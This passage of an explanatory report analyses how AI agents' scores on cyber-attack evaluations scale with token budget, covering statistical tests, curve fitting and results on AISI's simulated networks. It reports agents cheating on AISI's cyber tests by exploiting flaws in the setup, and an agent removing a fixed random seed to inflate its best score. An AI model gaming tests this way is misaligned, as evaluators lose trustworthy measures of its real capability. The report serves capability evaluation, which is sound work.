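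Suppose five runs succeed in the last doubling, which gives a slope of 4.7. If they belong to five different tasks, resampling tasks gives an interval of about 1 to 9. If they all belong to one task, the interval is 0 to 14, and more than a third of the samples have a slope of zero because they leave that task out. Resampling individual runs would give nearly the same interval in both cases.

Resampling fails when there are no new successes. Every resample then has a slope of zero, so the interval has zero width, as if the result were certain. The tester should instead use the 3/*n* bound, taking *n* as the number of tasks to be cautious.

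Recording which tasks the late successes come from also helps. *Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries* (2026), a study of models that turn compiled programs back into source code, compared repeated rounds of the same test. Tasks with a low chance of success were solved in some rounds but not others, while the total number solved changed comparatively little. Two equal scores may therefore come from solving different tasks.

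### Separate runs at each budget

A curve taken from single long runs can never fall, so it looks smooth even when it is based on little data. New runs at each budget reveal the noise. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) gave ten models with downloadable weights 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds to build prediction programs for four competitions from Kaggle, a data science platform. It took the median score of five successful runs for each combination of model, competition and budget.

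Only 23 of the 40 resulting curves never fell as the time budget grew. If time had made no difference, the three medians in a curve would have risen in order about one time in six, or in about 7 of the 40 curves. More time therefore helped overall, but five runs were often too few to show it for a given model. In one competition, the best median score was 0.9267 at 240 seconds and 0.9280 at 1,200 seconds, and noise can easily hide gains that small.

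The agents with 1,200 seconds also received different instructions, which focused on one machine-learning method, so the budget was not the only thing that changed. The chart of average performance rescales the scores at each budget so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0, which would hide any gain that all the models shared. A tester looking for a plateau should keep the instructions fixed and plot unscaled scores.

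Using separate runs for each budget also takes far more data. With 355 runs at 25 million tokens, another 355 at 50 million and success rates near 50%, chance alone can produce a difference of about 7 points between the scores, equivalent to a slope of 24. If the agent doesn't know its budget, a single set of 355 long runs gives a much more precise answer.

### Straight lines and S-curves

The slope test describes the curve up to the cap. To say anything about larger budgets, the tester has to assume a shape.

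The simplest performance curve is a straight line when token budget is plotted on a logarithmic axis, which is the pattern AISI found on its cyber tasks. Such a line can't continue forever, because a success rate has to stay between 0% and 100%. AISI's illustrative line would reach 100% at about 400 billion tokens and drops below zero under about 1 million. The real curve has to bend at both ends, but the straight part doesn't show where.

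Average performance can rise in a straight line even when success on every task levels off. *Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries* notes that with repeated independent attempts, the failure rate on each task falls exponentially. The average over many tasks falls much more slowly if some are far harder than others. Suppose there are four equally large groups of tasks, with success rates per attempt of 50%, 5%, 0.5% and 0.05%. The average success rate is 14% after one attempt, 36% after 10, 61% after 100 and 85% after 1,000, which is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. After 10,000 attempts it is 99.8%, and the curve flattens because the set contains no harder tasks. Without the hardest group, it would have flattened after a tenth as many attempts. AISI gives a similar explanation for long agent runs, where each increase in budget brings some longer tasks within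 reach. Where a curve bends therefore depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the model.

An alternative to the straight line is the log-sigmoid, an S-curve on a logarithmic axis:

*S*(*t*) = *S*ₘₐₓ / (1 + (*t*ₘᵢ_d/*t*)^*β*)

Here *S*<sub>max</sub> is the ceiling, *t*<sub>mid</sub> is the budget at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and *β* sets how steeply the score rises. The curve is nearly straight around the midpoint. The formula includes a ceiling, so a fit always produces one, even if the scores show no sign of levelling off.

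The table shows three curves that all pass through AISI's illustrative scores at 2 and 50 million tokens.

| Assumed shape | 2 million | 10 million | 50 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid with a ceiling of 40% | 5% | 16% | 30% | 39% |
| Straight line | 5% | 18% | 30% | 48% |
| Log-sigmoid with a ceiling of 100% | 5% | 13% | 30% | 66% |

The curves stay close together within the tested range, and at 10 million tokens the highest and lowest differ by less than 5 points. A tester with a few hundred runs would struggle to distinguish some of them. But at 500 million tokens the forecasts differ by 27 points.

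*DecompRL* (2026), a paper on training models to write programs in separate parts, uses another formula for the success rate after *k* attempts, exp(−*ak*⁻ᵇ), where *a* and *b* are positive constants. This curve always climbs towards 100% as *k* grows, so fitting it rules out a lower plateau in advance.

### How much a close fit shows

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance's AI research group Seed, provides the strongest case for the log-sigmoid. Its 134 long tasks cover science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games, and human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task. Five models each made three 12-hour runs on every task. The agents could submit work repeatedly and receive feedback, and the researchers tracked the best score so far on a scale from 0 to 100. The curves plot this score against elapsed time, so the results carry over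 to tokens only roughly.

The curves for individual tasks were irregular, but the curves averaged over all 134 tasks were smooth, and the log-sigmoid fitted them with a mean R² of 0.998. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a fitted curve accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

An R² this high is weaker evidence than it seems, because each average combines about 400 runs and a best-so-far score can only rise, so many smooth rising curves will fit well. The researchers published scores at two-hour intervals, and a straight line on a logarithmic axis fits the six scores for the Chinese model GLM-5.1 with an R² of 0.999. Over the full period, including the steep early rise, the straight line fits worse than the log-sigmoid, with a typical error of 0.72 points against 0.39. But three other S-curves, including the *DecompRL* formula with an adjustable ceiling, fit about as well as the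 log-sigmoid, with errors between 0.398 and 0.404. Zhu and colleagues concede that the choice among S-curves "cannot rest on fit" and prefer the log-sigmoid on theoretical grounds.

The slope test gives a clearer picture of where the models stood after 12 hours.

| Model | Score at 2 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | Slope from 6 to 12 hours (points per tenfold increase in time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
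| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 51.3 | 10.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 44.5 | 48.4 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 9.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 32.9 | 37.4 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.0 | 31.0 | 6.6 |

No model had levelled off. Opus 4.8's gains shrank from 6.7 points between 2 and 4 hours to 3.2 between 6 and 12, while GLM-5.1 gained about 4.5 points in each of those doublings of time. GPT-5.4's slowdown may be partly due to interruptions in OpenAI's service, which became more frequent after the sixth hour.

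Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the log-sigmoid can forecast. They fitted it to the first 6.5 hours and predicted scores up to 12 hours, with a typical error below 1 point for every model. This supports the S-curve, because extending each model's rise between 2 and 6 hours as a straight line would have put the 12-hour scores of four models 1.0 to 2.5 points too high, with only GLM-5.1 about right. But going from 6.5 to 12 hours is less than one doubling. The log-sigmoid also fitted runs of up to 72 hours, but only for two models on 18 tasks, and it was fitted to the whole period, so this did not test its forecasts.

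The fitted ceiling is a weak guide to a model's limit. Zhu and colleagues warn that it applies to the period they fitted, since a longer run may let the model reach new parts of a task. Averages are also a poor guide to any one task. In one run, GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct a published analysis of gravitational waves. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by 0.1 points or more. After broad changes had stopped helping, the feedback showed that one part of the analysis was especially weak, and the agent raised its score on that part from 64 to 89 between the fourth and fifth hours. Stopping the run during the flat stretch would have meant missing the largest jump.

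In Zhu and colleagues' theory, each solved part of a task helps the agent solve others. Progress is slow at first, when there is little to build on, and again at the end, when little remains. The share *x* of the attainable score grows with log time at the rate *βx*(1 − *x*), which gives the log-sigmoid. The theory assumes that tasks have no severe bottlenecks and that their midpoints lie close together. Cyber tests may break both assumptions. A range is a long chain of steps in which one obstacle can block everything after it, and the tokens needed for different CTF tasks vary enormously. Zhu and colleagues expect long plateaus or several separate rises under such conditions.

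A best-so-far curve can also rise through luck. To check for this, Zhu and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 either one continuous run of 12 hours or six fresh runs of 2 hours on each of 17 tasks. The continuous runs scored 43.0 points, compared with 36.1 for the best of the six fresh runs, so repeated sampling probably doesn't explain most of the models' later progress. But luck played a large part in an early version of a task based on the computer game NetHack. An agent removed a fixed random seed so that its results would vary more. Its best score over 311 submissions was 1,501, while its average was 484. When scores vary this much, the curve can keep rising even if the agent's play doesn't improve.

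### Runs that stop before they succeed

Runs cut off by a shared token cap cause no problem at budgets below the cap. Runs that stop early for other reasons are harder to handle, because counting them as failures at every larger budget can flatten the curve even when performance would have kept improving.

The Kaplan–Meier method, from survival analysis, corrects success rates for runs that were interrupted. Suppose four of ten runs succeed within 10 million tokens, and a server failure then ends three others. Of the three runs that continue, one succeeds at 30 million and two reach the cap of 50 million. Counting the interrupted runs as failures gives a success rate of 50%. The Kaplan–Meier method instead uses only the runs still going at each point. Six in ten runs had not succeeded by 10 million tokens, and two thirds of those that continued never did, so the estimated failure rate is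 0.6 × 2/3, or 40%, and the estimated success rate is 60%.

This correction is valid only if the stopped runs would have done about as well as the others. That is plausible when a server failure stopped the run, but not when McFadyen and colleagues' rule ended it because the agent kept submitting the same answer, since those agents were probably stuck. On SWE-Bench Pro with correctness feedback, 68.7% of runs succeeded, 31.0% ended because of repeated answers, and only 0.3% reached the cap. Counting the repeated-answer runs as failures gives the right score for that protocol, but it doesn't show what the agents would have done if the scaffold had made them continue. A tester can check how much the stopping rule matters by calculating the curve with the correction and again with those runs counted as failures, then comparing the two.

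AISI also accounts for censoring when it estimates time horizons. It fits an S-curve to the rates of success within a given token budget, so each horizon applies only to that budget.

A tester can also learn about larger budgets by continuing only some of the unfinished runs. Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, use this idea to predict how many steps an agent will need for a task. Their method randomly selects which runs to continue and weights each observed miss by one divided by the probability that its run was selected. On average, this corrects for the runs it didn't continue. The selection must not depend on how promising a run looks, and every run must have some chance of being selected.

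The same approach works for a performance curve. Suppose 200 of 355 runs are unfinished at 50 million tokens, and the tester continues a random 50 of them to 200 million. If three succeed, each represents four runs, so the estimate is 12 new successes, or a rise of 3.4 points over two doublings. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 9.3 points. But it measures success at 200 million tokens directly, and it uses at most 7.5 billion additional tokens, compared with up to 30 billion for continuing all 200 runs. To continue runs later, the tester has to save the state of every unfinished run, including files and running programs.

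### Forecasting from cheaper runs

Nobody has yet shown that runs with small token budgets can reliably predict scores at much larger budgets. In July 2026 AISI listed this as an open question. It said it was developing forecasting methods and that a technical paper on decomposing the curves was forthcoming.

Separating the causes of a model's gains could help show whether its curve has levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues distinguish between a model's reach, meaning the tasks it solves in at least two runs, and its reliability, or how often it solves those tasks. Suppose a model has 40 of the 71 CTF tasks within reach at 25 million tokens. If later successes all come from those 40 tasks, the model is only becoming more reliable, and its score cannot rise above 56%. This limit does not apply if they come from other tasks, so two models with the same slope can differ greatly in how much they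 can still improve.

How a developer trained the model may also matter. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) distinguishes methods that improve performance only up to the largest amount of compute per task used in training from methods that keep working beyond it. If a model's gains end at that amount, a forecast based on smaller budgets will be too high. Outside testers usually don't know what that amount is. Tillman argues that continued gains beyond it make evaluations of dangerous capabilities much harder.

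A tester can at least check a forecasting method on existing data. To predict the score at 200 million tokens from runs of up to 50 million, the tester first fits the curve to the results up to 12.5 million tokens, predicts the score at 50 million, and compares that prediction with the actual score. Both forecasts extend the curve by two doublings of the token budget. If the forecast for 50 million tokens is off by 8 points, the tester should allow for at least as large an error in the forecast for 200 million. The error could be larger because the curve could bend anywhere above 50 million tokens.

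## What cyber evaluations show up to 100 million tokens

Forecasts from smaller runs are still unreliable, so the best evidence about large budgets comes from runs that use tens of millions of tokens. In AISI's cyber tests, most of the models were still improving at the token limit.

### CTF tasks at up to 50 million tokens

AISI and Irregular published their joint study in March 2026. Each organisation used some of its own private cyber tasks to compare models released before November 2025 with models released that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. These limits may be fairly close, since the hypothetical agent from the first section, which compacts its history at 130,000 tokens, would use about 70 million tokens in 1,000 turns. AISI's scaffold used compaction, and Irregular's did something similar.

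Older and newer models both succeeded more often with larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more. AISI concluded that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than cyber evaluations typically allow. The two organisations used different tasks and measured budgets in different units, but both found the same pattern, so a quirk of one task set is unlikely to explain it.

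On about 8% of AISI's tasks, agents first succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. This figure counts tasks, so it does not translate directly into a success rate. Those tasks would add 1.6 percentage points to the average success rate if agents solved each one in one run out of five, and 8 points if they solved them in every run. Late successes on tasks that other runs had solved earlier would raise the average further. The 8% also depends on the choice of tasks, since a set of easy exercises would have had no late first successes.

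Average success across all tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so even a modest further gain on hard tasks takes exponentially more tokens.

Before late 2025, a floor effect may have hidden much of this benefit from larger budgets, because models could barely do the harder tasks. In Irregular's evaluations, scores on hard tasks had recently risen from near zero to roughly 60%.

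AISI tested only cybersecurity tasks, and it notes that METR's work suggests the gains may not continue at high budgets for all software engineering. The samples were large enough to show that the budget mattered but too small to estimate success rates precisely. AISI could not say how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the models. Old and new models ran in the same type of scaffold, so the difference between their results is evidence that the models contributed. Comparisons with plateaus in earlier studies are less reliable, because a scaffold without compaction may have stopped those agents when their context windows filled.

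According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level CTF task, the hardest kind, before April 2025. A year later Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded in 73% of its runs on such tasks with up to 50 million tokens. A few weeks after that, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives expert-level scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. All four percentages are consistent with 105 runs per model, such as five runs on each of 21 tasks. If that was the design, GPT-5.5 had only three more successful runs than Mythos Preview.

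### Two simulated networks

CTF tasks test one skill at a time, while a cyber range tests whether an agent can combine many skills over a long attack. In The Last Ones, the agent starts inside a company's network without passwords or accounts. The network has about 20 machines in four separate parts. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The second range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

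In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on both ranges, from GPT-4o (August 2024) to Opus 4.6 (February 2026). At 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens brought gains of "up to 59%". Progress rose linearly with the logarithm of the token budget, "with no observed plateau".

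The 59% is almost certainly a relative gain. A gain of 59 percentage points would be about 19 of the 32 steps and would take Opus 4.6 from 9.8 steps to nearly 29, but the best single run in the study completed only 22. A relative gain of 59% would take it to 15.6 steps, close to the average of 16 that AISI later reported for that model at 100 million tokens.

Opus 4.6 completed about six more steps when given ten times as many tokens. By comparison, eighteen months of new models had raised the average at 10 million tokens by about eight steps. Folkerts and colleagues emphasise that an operator needs no technical skill to get the six extra steps, because raising a token limit takes only money.

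But if Opus 4.6 kept gaining about six steps for each tenfold increase in tokens, it would need about 38 billion tokens per run to complete all 32 steps of the attack on average. Each run would cost about $32,000 at AISI's price of $85 per 100 million tokens. The trend probably wouldn't hold that far, since a single step that the model can't do would stop its progress. Two months later, a newer model completed the range with a small fraction of that budget.

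The steps also differ in length. Folkerts and colleagues estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours for the whole attack and about 6 hours for the 22 steps completed in the best run. That is an average of 16 minutes for each of the first 22 steps, compared with 48 minutes for each of the last ten. In later posts, AISI estimated roughly 20 hours for the whole attack. Agents tend to need more tokens for work that takes people longer, so a plot of steps against tokens may flatten towards the end even if the agent is working as well as before.

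Whether a curve looks flat can also depend on which result the tester plots. Opus 4.6 never completed The Last Ones at any budget up to 100 million tokens. A tester who recorded only complete attacks would have seen 0% at every budget, which is a floor effect. But the average number of steps the model completed rose by more than half over the last tenfold increase in budget, so it was making use of the extra tokens.

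Cooling Tower was much harder for these models. The most recent ones averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of its seven steps, and the best run reached three.

### The first complete attacks

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, as many as the best single run in the earlier study. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

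Reports differ on how many runs GPT-5.5 completed. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives 2 out of 10, the figure AISI announced on 30 April. AISI's May post gives 3 out of 10 and doesn't explain the change.

| AISI's report | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Seven models, up to Opus 4.6 | Best run 22 of 32 steps | Best run 3 of 7 steps |
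| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 runs complete | No complete run |
| 30 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 runs complete | No complete run |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 runs complete | No complete run |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 runs complete | 3 of 10 runs complete |

Ten runs can establish that a model can complete the attack, but they give only a rough idea of how often. With 3 successes in 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, and with 6 in 10, from 26% to 88%. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes more than a third of the time. The difference between 2 and 3 for GPT-5.5 is smaller still. The newer checkpoint's completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved, because no model had completed that range before.

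The first checkpoint failed on Cooling Tower because the agent got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A low score on a range can be misleading, since a model that could do six of the seven steps would score close to zero if it couldn't do the first.

### Which models were still improving at the limit

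AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens and said it expected further gains beyond that. According to The Decoder, AISI said after testing GPT-5.5 that even the best models had not plateaued. McFadyen and colleagues checked this in June with the slope test from the previous section, which counts gains below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens as weak growth.

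On the CTF suite, all ten models were still above that threshold at 50 million tokens. They ranged from OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, to the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, so the result does not depend on the newest models. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, because every model passed and a single new success in 355 runs would not have been enough to do so.

The threshold is low, however, so a model that passed it may have been gaining very little. McFadyen and colleagues also measured how fast each model improved from its first successes onwards. On the CTF suite, this rate had a rank correlation of 0.944 with release date, where 1 would mean that each model improved faster than all those released before it. So the older models were still improving at the limit, but the newer ones got much of the benefit of a large budget.

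On The Last Ones, performance was still rising between 50 and 100 million tokens for GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It had levelled off for Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models, and for the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

This is compatible with the finding of "no observed plateau", because Folkerts and colleagues compared 10 million tokens with 100 million, while the slope test uses only the last doubling. Suppose a model completes five steps by 10 million tokens, eight by 40 million and no more after that. The number of completed steps rises 60% over the tenfold increase, but the slope over the last doubling is zero.

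With five runs per model, a single new step in one run is enough to pass the slope test on this range. Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview therefore made no further progress in the second half of the budget in any of their five runs. This is weak evidence about other runs. Even if 45% of runs made progress in that stretch, there would be a 5% chance that none of the five would.

### A low plateau and a high one

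Sonnet 4.5 levelled off with most of the attack's steps incomplete, and tens of millions of additional tokens did not get it any further. McFadyen and colleagues think it had probably reached the limit of its abilities. After it stalled, its curve looks the same as that of a model facing a task it can't do, but this isn't quite a floor effect as defined earlier, because the model completed some of the early steps.

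Mythos Preview levelled off near the maximum score on The Last Ones. A run can't score any higher once it has completed all 32 steps, so each completed run leaves less room for the average to rise. For example, if six of ten runs finish and the other four stall at 20 steps, the average is 27.2 steps, or 85%. Even if a larger budget allowed all four to finish, the score would rise by only 15 points. The model might well make good use of another 100 million tokens on a longer attack, but The Last Ones is too short to measure that.

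Completed runs also reduce the amount of data. If three of the five Mythos runs in the slope analysis had finished before 50 million tokens, only two could have made progress after that. With only two runs, it would be hard to rule out even a 78% chance of progress per run. Completed runs also help reconcile the slope analysis with AISI's April report that Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit. That report covered the first checkpoint, which completed the range half as often and so had more runs that could still gain steps.

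Testers need to follow up on the two plateaus differently. To learn more about Mythos Preview, they need a harder range, such as AISI's Zero Energy. A harder range would be useless for Sonnet 4.5, so they need to find out what stopped it instead.

A curve of progress against tokens can't show why a model stalls. In July 2026, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5. AISI points out that a model could stall because it lacks the security skill for a particular step or because it can't keep a long plan going. GLM-5.2's fast start suggests that it had no general problem with using tokens efficiently, but is consistent with either explanation.

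To tell whether the agent lacks one skill or has a more general problem, a tester could start new runs just after the step where it stalled, with whatever access that step would have given it. If the agent then makes good progress, one missing skill was probably holding it back, but if it soon stalls again, the problem is more likely to be general. Reading the transcripts would also help show whether the agent fails at the same step in every run or keeps losing track of what it has already done.

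### How far the range results can be trusted

For several models, the number of runs falls sharply above 10 million tokens. In AISI's April chart for The Last Ones, the averages for Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Sonnet 4.5 come from 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that. GPT-5.3-Codex goes from ten runs to five. GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7 have no runs above 10 million, so the chart can't show whether they would have levelled off. Only Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have ten runs up to 100 million.

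A change in the number of runs can distort the curve. Suppose 15 runs average six steps at 10 million tokens, and the five that continue happen to average eight. The line then jumps from six to eight at 10 million, even though no agent has completed another step. If the five are worse than the rest, the line drops and may hide a real gain. Plotting only the five long runs over the whole range avoids the problem. The rise for Opus 4.6 is more trustworthy than most because the same ten runs cover the whole curve.

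The Last Ones is also a single task, which is a problem that more runs would not solve. If step 12 needs a skill that a model lacks, every run will stall there, and the result may look like a general limit on the use of large budgets. The CTF result is more robust in this respect because it covers 71 separate tasks. AISI says its open-weight results were broadly consistent across its other ranges, but it treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the CTF suite because there are so few of them.

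The simulated networks are also easier targets than many real ones. The agent starts with access to the network, and AISI placed vulnerabilities in The Last Ones for it to find. No defenders are watching, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

The Last Ones has no defenders, so an agent can try one approach after another for 100 million tokens without being shut out. On a network with active monitoring, a defender might remove the agent after its first clumsy attempt, leaving its remaining tokens useless. Scores on a defended network might therefore level off much earlier. The results also cover only attacks, and defensive security work may respond differently to a larger budget.

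Some of the successes may have come from cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent might, for instance, recover a flag through a flaw in the test setup without solving the exercise. A longer run gives it more time to find such a shortcut, so cheating could keep a curve rising even when the model's skill at the intended task has stopped helping. All the completion counts in the table predate that report. Reading the transcript of a late success would help show how the agent achieved it.

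### Budgets above 100 million tokens

There is very little published evidence above 100 million tokens. In May, AISI predicted from shorter runs that performance on its ranges would probably keep improving beyond that budget, especially for recent models. In July, it reported that the latest models had scored even higher on its CTF tasks with budgets of more than 100 million tokens. It did not name the models or give their scores or the number of runs, so readers cannot tell whether success was still rising at the same rate.

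Testing the next doubling on The Last Ones, to 200 million tokens, would be fairly cheap. At AISI's price, one run would cost about $170, and ten would cost about $1,700. If Opus 4.6 continued along its straight line, it would complete just under two more steps than at 100 million tokens. Ten runs might not be enough to detect that gain, because it is small compared with the differences between runs. But if the tester continued the original runs instead of starting new ones, any further step would be a gain from the larger budget.

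## Checking whether the tasks are too easy

A larger budget can raise a score only on tasks that the model doesn't already solve. The Last Ones range is a single task with a known number of steps, so it was easy to see that Mythos Preview had levelled off because it had nearly finished. This is harder to spot in a suite of 100 tasks. If most of them are short enough for any recent model to finish within a million tokens, the average score soon levels off, even if the model would use 50 million tokens well on longer tasks.

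### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI's July 2026 comparison of token use with human time covered 211 of METR's software tasks, attempted by 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, and 78 CTF tasks, attempted by 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. For each task, AISI counted only the successful run that used the fewest tokens, so its figures leave out much of the waste in a typical run and are close to the minimum that current agents need.

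The number of tokens rose with human time as a power law whose exponent was roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If the exponent applies to human time, a task that takes humans ten times as long needs about five times as many tokens with an exponent of 0.7, and ten times as many with an exponent of 1.0.

An exponent of 1.0 does not fit AISI's round figures of thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so that exponent allows only 60 times as many tokens. Going from thousands to millions is an increase of about 1,000 times, which requires an exponent of about 1.7. Even if "thousands" means 9,000 and "millions" means exactly one million, the exponent has to be about 1.15.

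AISI does not say whether it raised human time or tokens to the power 0.7. If it raised tokens to that power, tokens would grow as human time to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The table compares the possible readings, assuming that a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens.

| Reading | 1 minute | 1 hour | 8 hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens grow as time to the power 0.7 | 5,000 | 88,000 | 380,000 | 1.2 million |
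| Tokens grow in proportion to time | 5,000 | 300,000 | 2.4 million | 12 million |
| Tokens grow as time to the power 1.43 | 5,000 | 1.7 million | 34 million | 340 million |
| AISI's round figures | Thousands | Millions | Not given | Billions |

The steepest reading comes closest to the round figures, but AISI's results on long CTF tasks contradict it. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, in every run, with only 2.5 million tokens. The proportional reading predicts about that many tokens for eight hours, while the steepest reading predicts 34 million. AISI also describes compute as rising "in proportion to" human time. The results on The Last Ones are less clear. For its 20 hours of expert work, the proportional reading predicts 6 million tokens and the steepest predicts 125 million, while models needed a budget of at least 30 million.

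The most likely explanation is that AISI fitted tokens as a power of time and that its round figures overstate how fast the tokens grow. The figure for a week's work cannot come from the CTF tasks, because the longest takes 12 hours. It does match AISI's example of MirrorCode, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens in that test on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

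The fitted exponent may be too low. The data include only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, so tasks that no agent solved are left out. The long tasks among these are probably the ones that need the most tokens. A tester would do better to measure tokens per human hour in a few pilot runs than to rely on either version of AISI's figures.

Whatever the exact exponent, the shape of the curve depends on how long the tasks are. If a suite's longest task takes a human an hour, then at 5,000 tokens per human minute an agent needs about 300,000 tokens to finish it, or 3 million if the agent is ten times less efficient than the best run on record. With a budget of 50 million tokens, a model's score on that suite would level off early even if the model could do a week's work unaided. On a suite with equal numbers of tasks lasting 1 to 2 hours, 2 to 4 hours and 4 to 8 hours,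 the score would rise steadily, because each doubling of the budget would let the model finish roughly as many new tasks as the previous doubling did.

### Larger tasks or more effort

A rising curve can therefore have two explanations. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2026) points out that models may be using more compute to complete larger tasks, which would also take a person longer, or they may be using more compute, relative to the cost of human labour, on tasks of the same size. Greenblatt thinks only the second should count as inference scaling.

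Suppose an agent solves a task that takes a human one hour with 1 million tokens, and a ten-hour task with 10 million. It used 1 million tokens per human hour on both, so the larger budget let it complete a longer task at the same rate. Now suppose the agent solves the one-hour task in 30% of runs with a budget of 1 million tokens and in 60% with 10 million. Here the larger budget improved its chances on the same task, but the agent used up to ten times as many tokens.

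Greenblatt expects that models, like human workers, will at first need about twice the compute for a task twice as long. Beyond a certain length, which depends on the model, he expects returns to get worse. In areas where answers are easy to check, doubling the length of task a model can do might then take eight times the compute. These numbers are guesses, which Greenblatt illustrated with invented data. AISI's analysis can't test whether returns get worse, because it used only the successful run with the fewest tokens for each task.

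In a reply, the philosopher Toby Ord noted that METR's data look better than proportional at first, since the time horizon for some models seems to grow as the fifth power of compute or faster. Greenblatt answered that METR's curves show what happens when a tester cuts agents off early. An agent that leaves necessary work until its budget is nearly gone, as GPT-5 did, scores badly at every smaller budget, even if it might have done well by planning for a smaller budget from the start. Ord agreed this was a good point. The curves therefore probably understate performance at small budgets and make the early rise look too steep.

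This distinction matters for interpreting a plateau because once the token budget is large enough for the length of every task in the suite, raising it further can improve the score only through more effort on the same tasks. If a model's score on one-hour tasks is flat between 5 and 50 million tokens, extra effort probably doesn't help it with one-hour tasks. The model might still make good use of 50 million tokens on a task that takes a person 40 hours.

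A tester who knows how long each task takes a human can separate the two effects by plotting success against tokens per human hour, with one curve for short tasks and another for long ones. If both curves level off at a similar number of tokens per human hour, the suite's overall success rate rose mainly because long tasks got the tokens they needed. If the curves keep rising well past that point, extra effort helps too.

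Greenblatt's main concern is that gains from extra effort must end once the AI costs more than a person. Cyber tasks are still far from that limit. At AISI's price of $85 per 100 million tokens, the 30 million tokens needed to complete The Last Ones cost about $26, or roughly $1.30 for each hour the task would take an expert.

### An example with 100 tasks

In a hypothetical suite of 100 tasks, the agent always solves 70 easy ones within 10 million tokens. Another ten are impossible, perhaps because the server the agent is supposed to attack never starts. The other 20 are hard, and the agent's success rate on them rises from 20% at 10 million tokens to 50% at 100 million.

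| Tasks | Number | Success at 10 million | Success at 100 million | Once the agent always solves the hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hard | 20 | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Impossible | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Whole suite | 100 | 74% | 80% | 90% |

If *h*(*t*) is the success rate on the hard tasks with *t* tokens, the score on the whole suite is

*S*(*t*) = 0.70 + 0.20 × *h*(*t*)

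Each point the agent gains on the hard tasks adds a fifth of a point to the suite score, so a rise of 30 points on those tasks raises the suite score by 6. With only 3 hard tasks and 87 easy ones, the same improvement would add 0.9 of a point. That gain would fall below McFadyen and colleagues' threshold of 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, and a tester would report weak growth even though the model's success rate on hard tasks had more than doubled.

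Plotting the hard tasks separately makes the rise easier to see, but it adds no data. With five runs per task, about 30 runs first succeed between 10 and 100 million tokens, whether the tester counts them out of all 500 runs or out of the 100 on hard tasks. The slope and its uncertainty both grow. If no run had succeeded in the last doubling, the 3/*n* bound from earlier would allow a slope of up to 2 points for the whole suite and up to 10 for the hard tasks. The threshold also has to rise, because 1 point on the whole suite corresponds to 5 points on the hard tasks.

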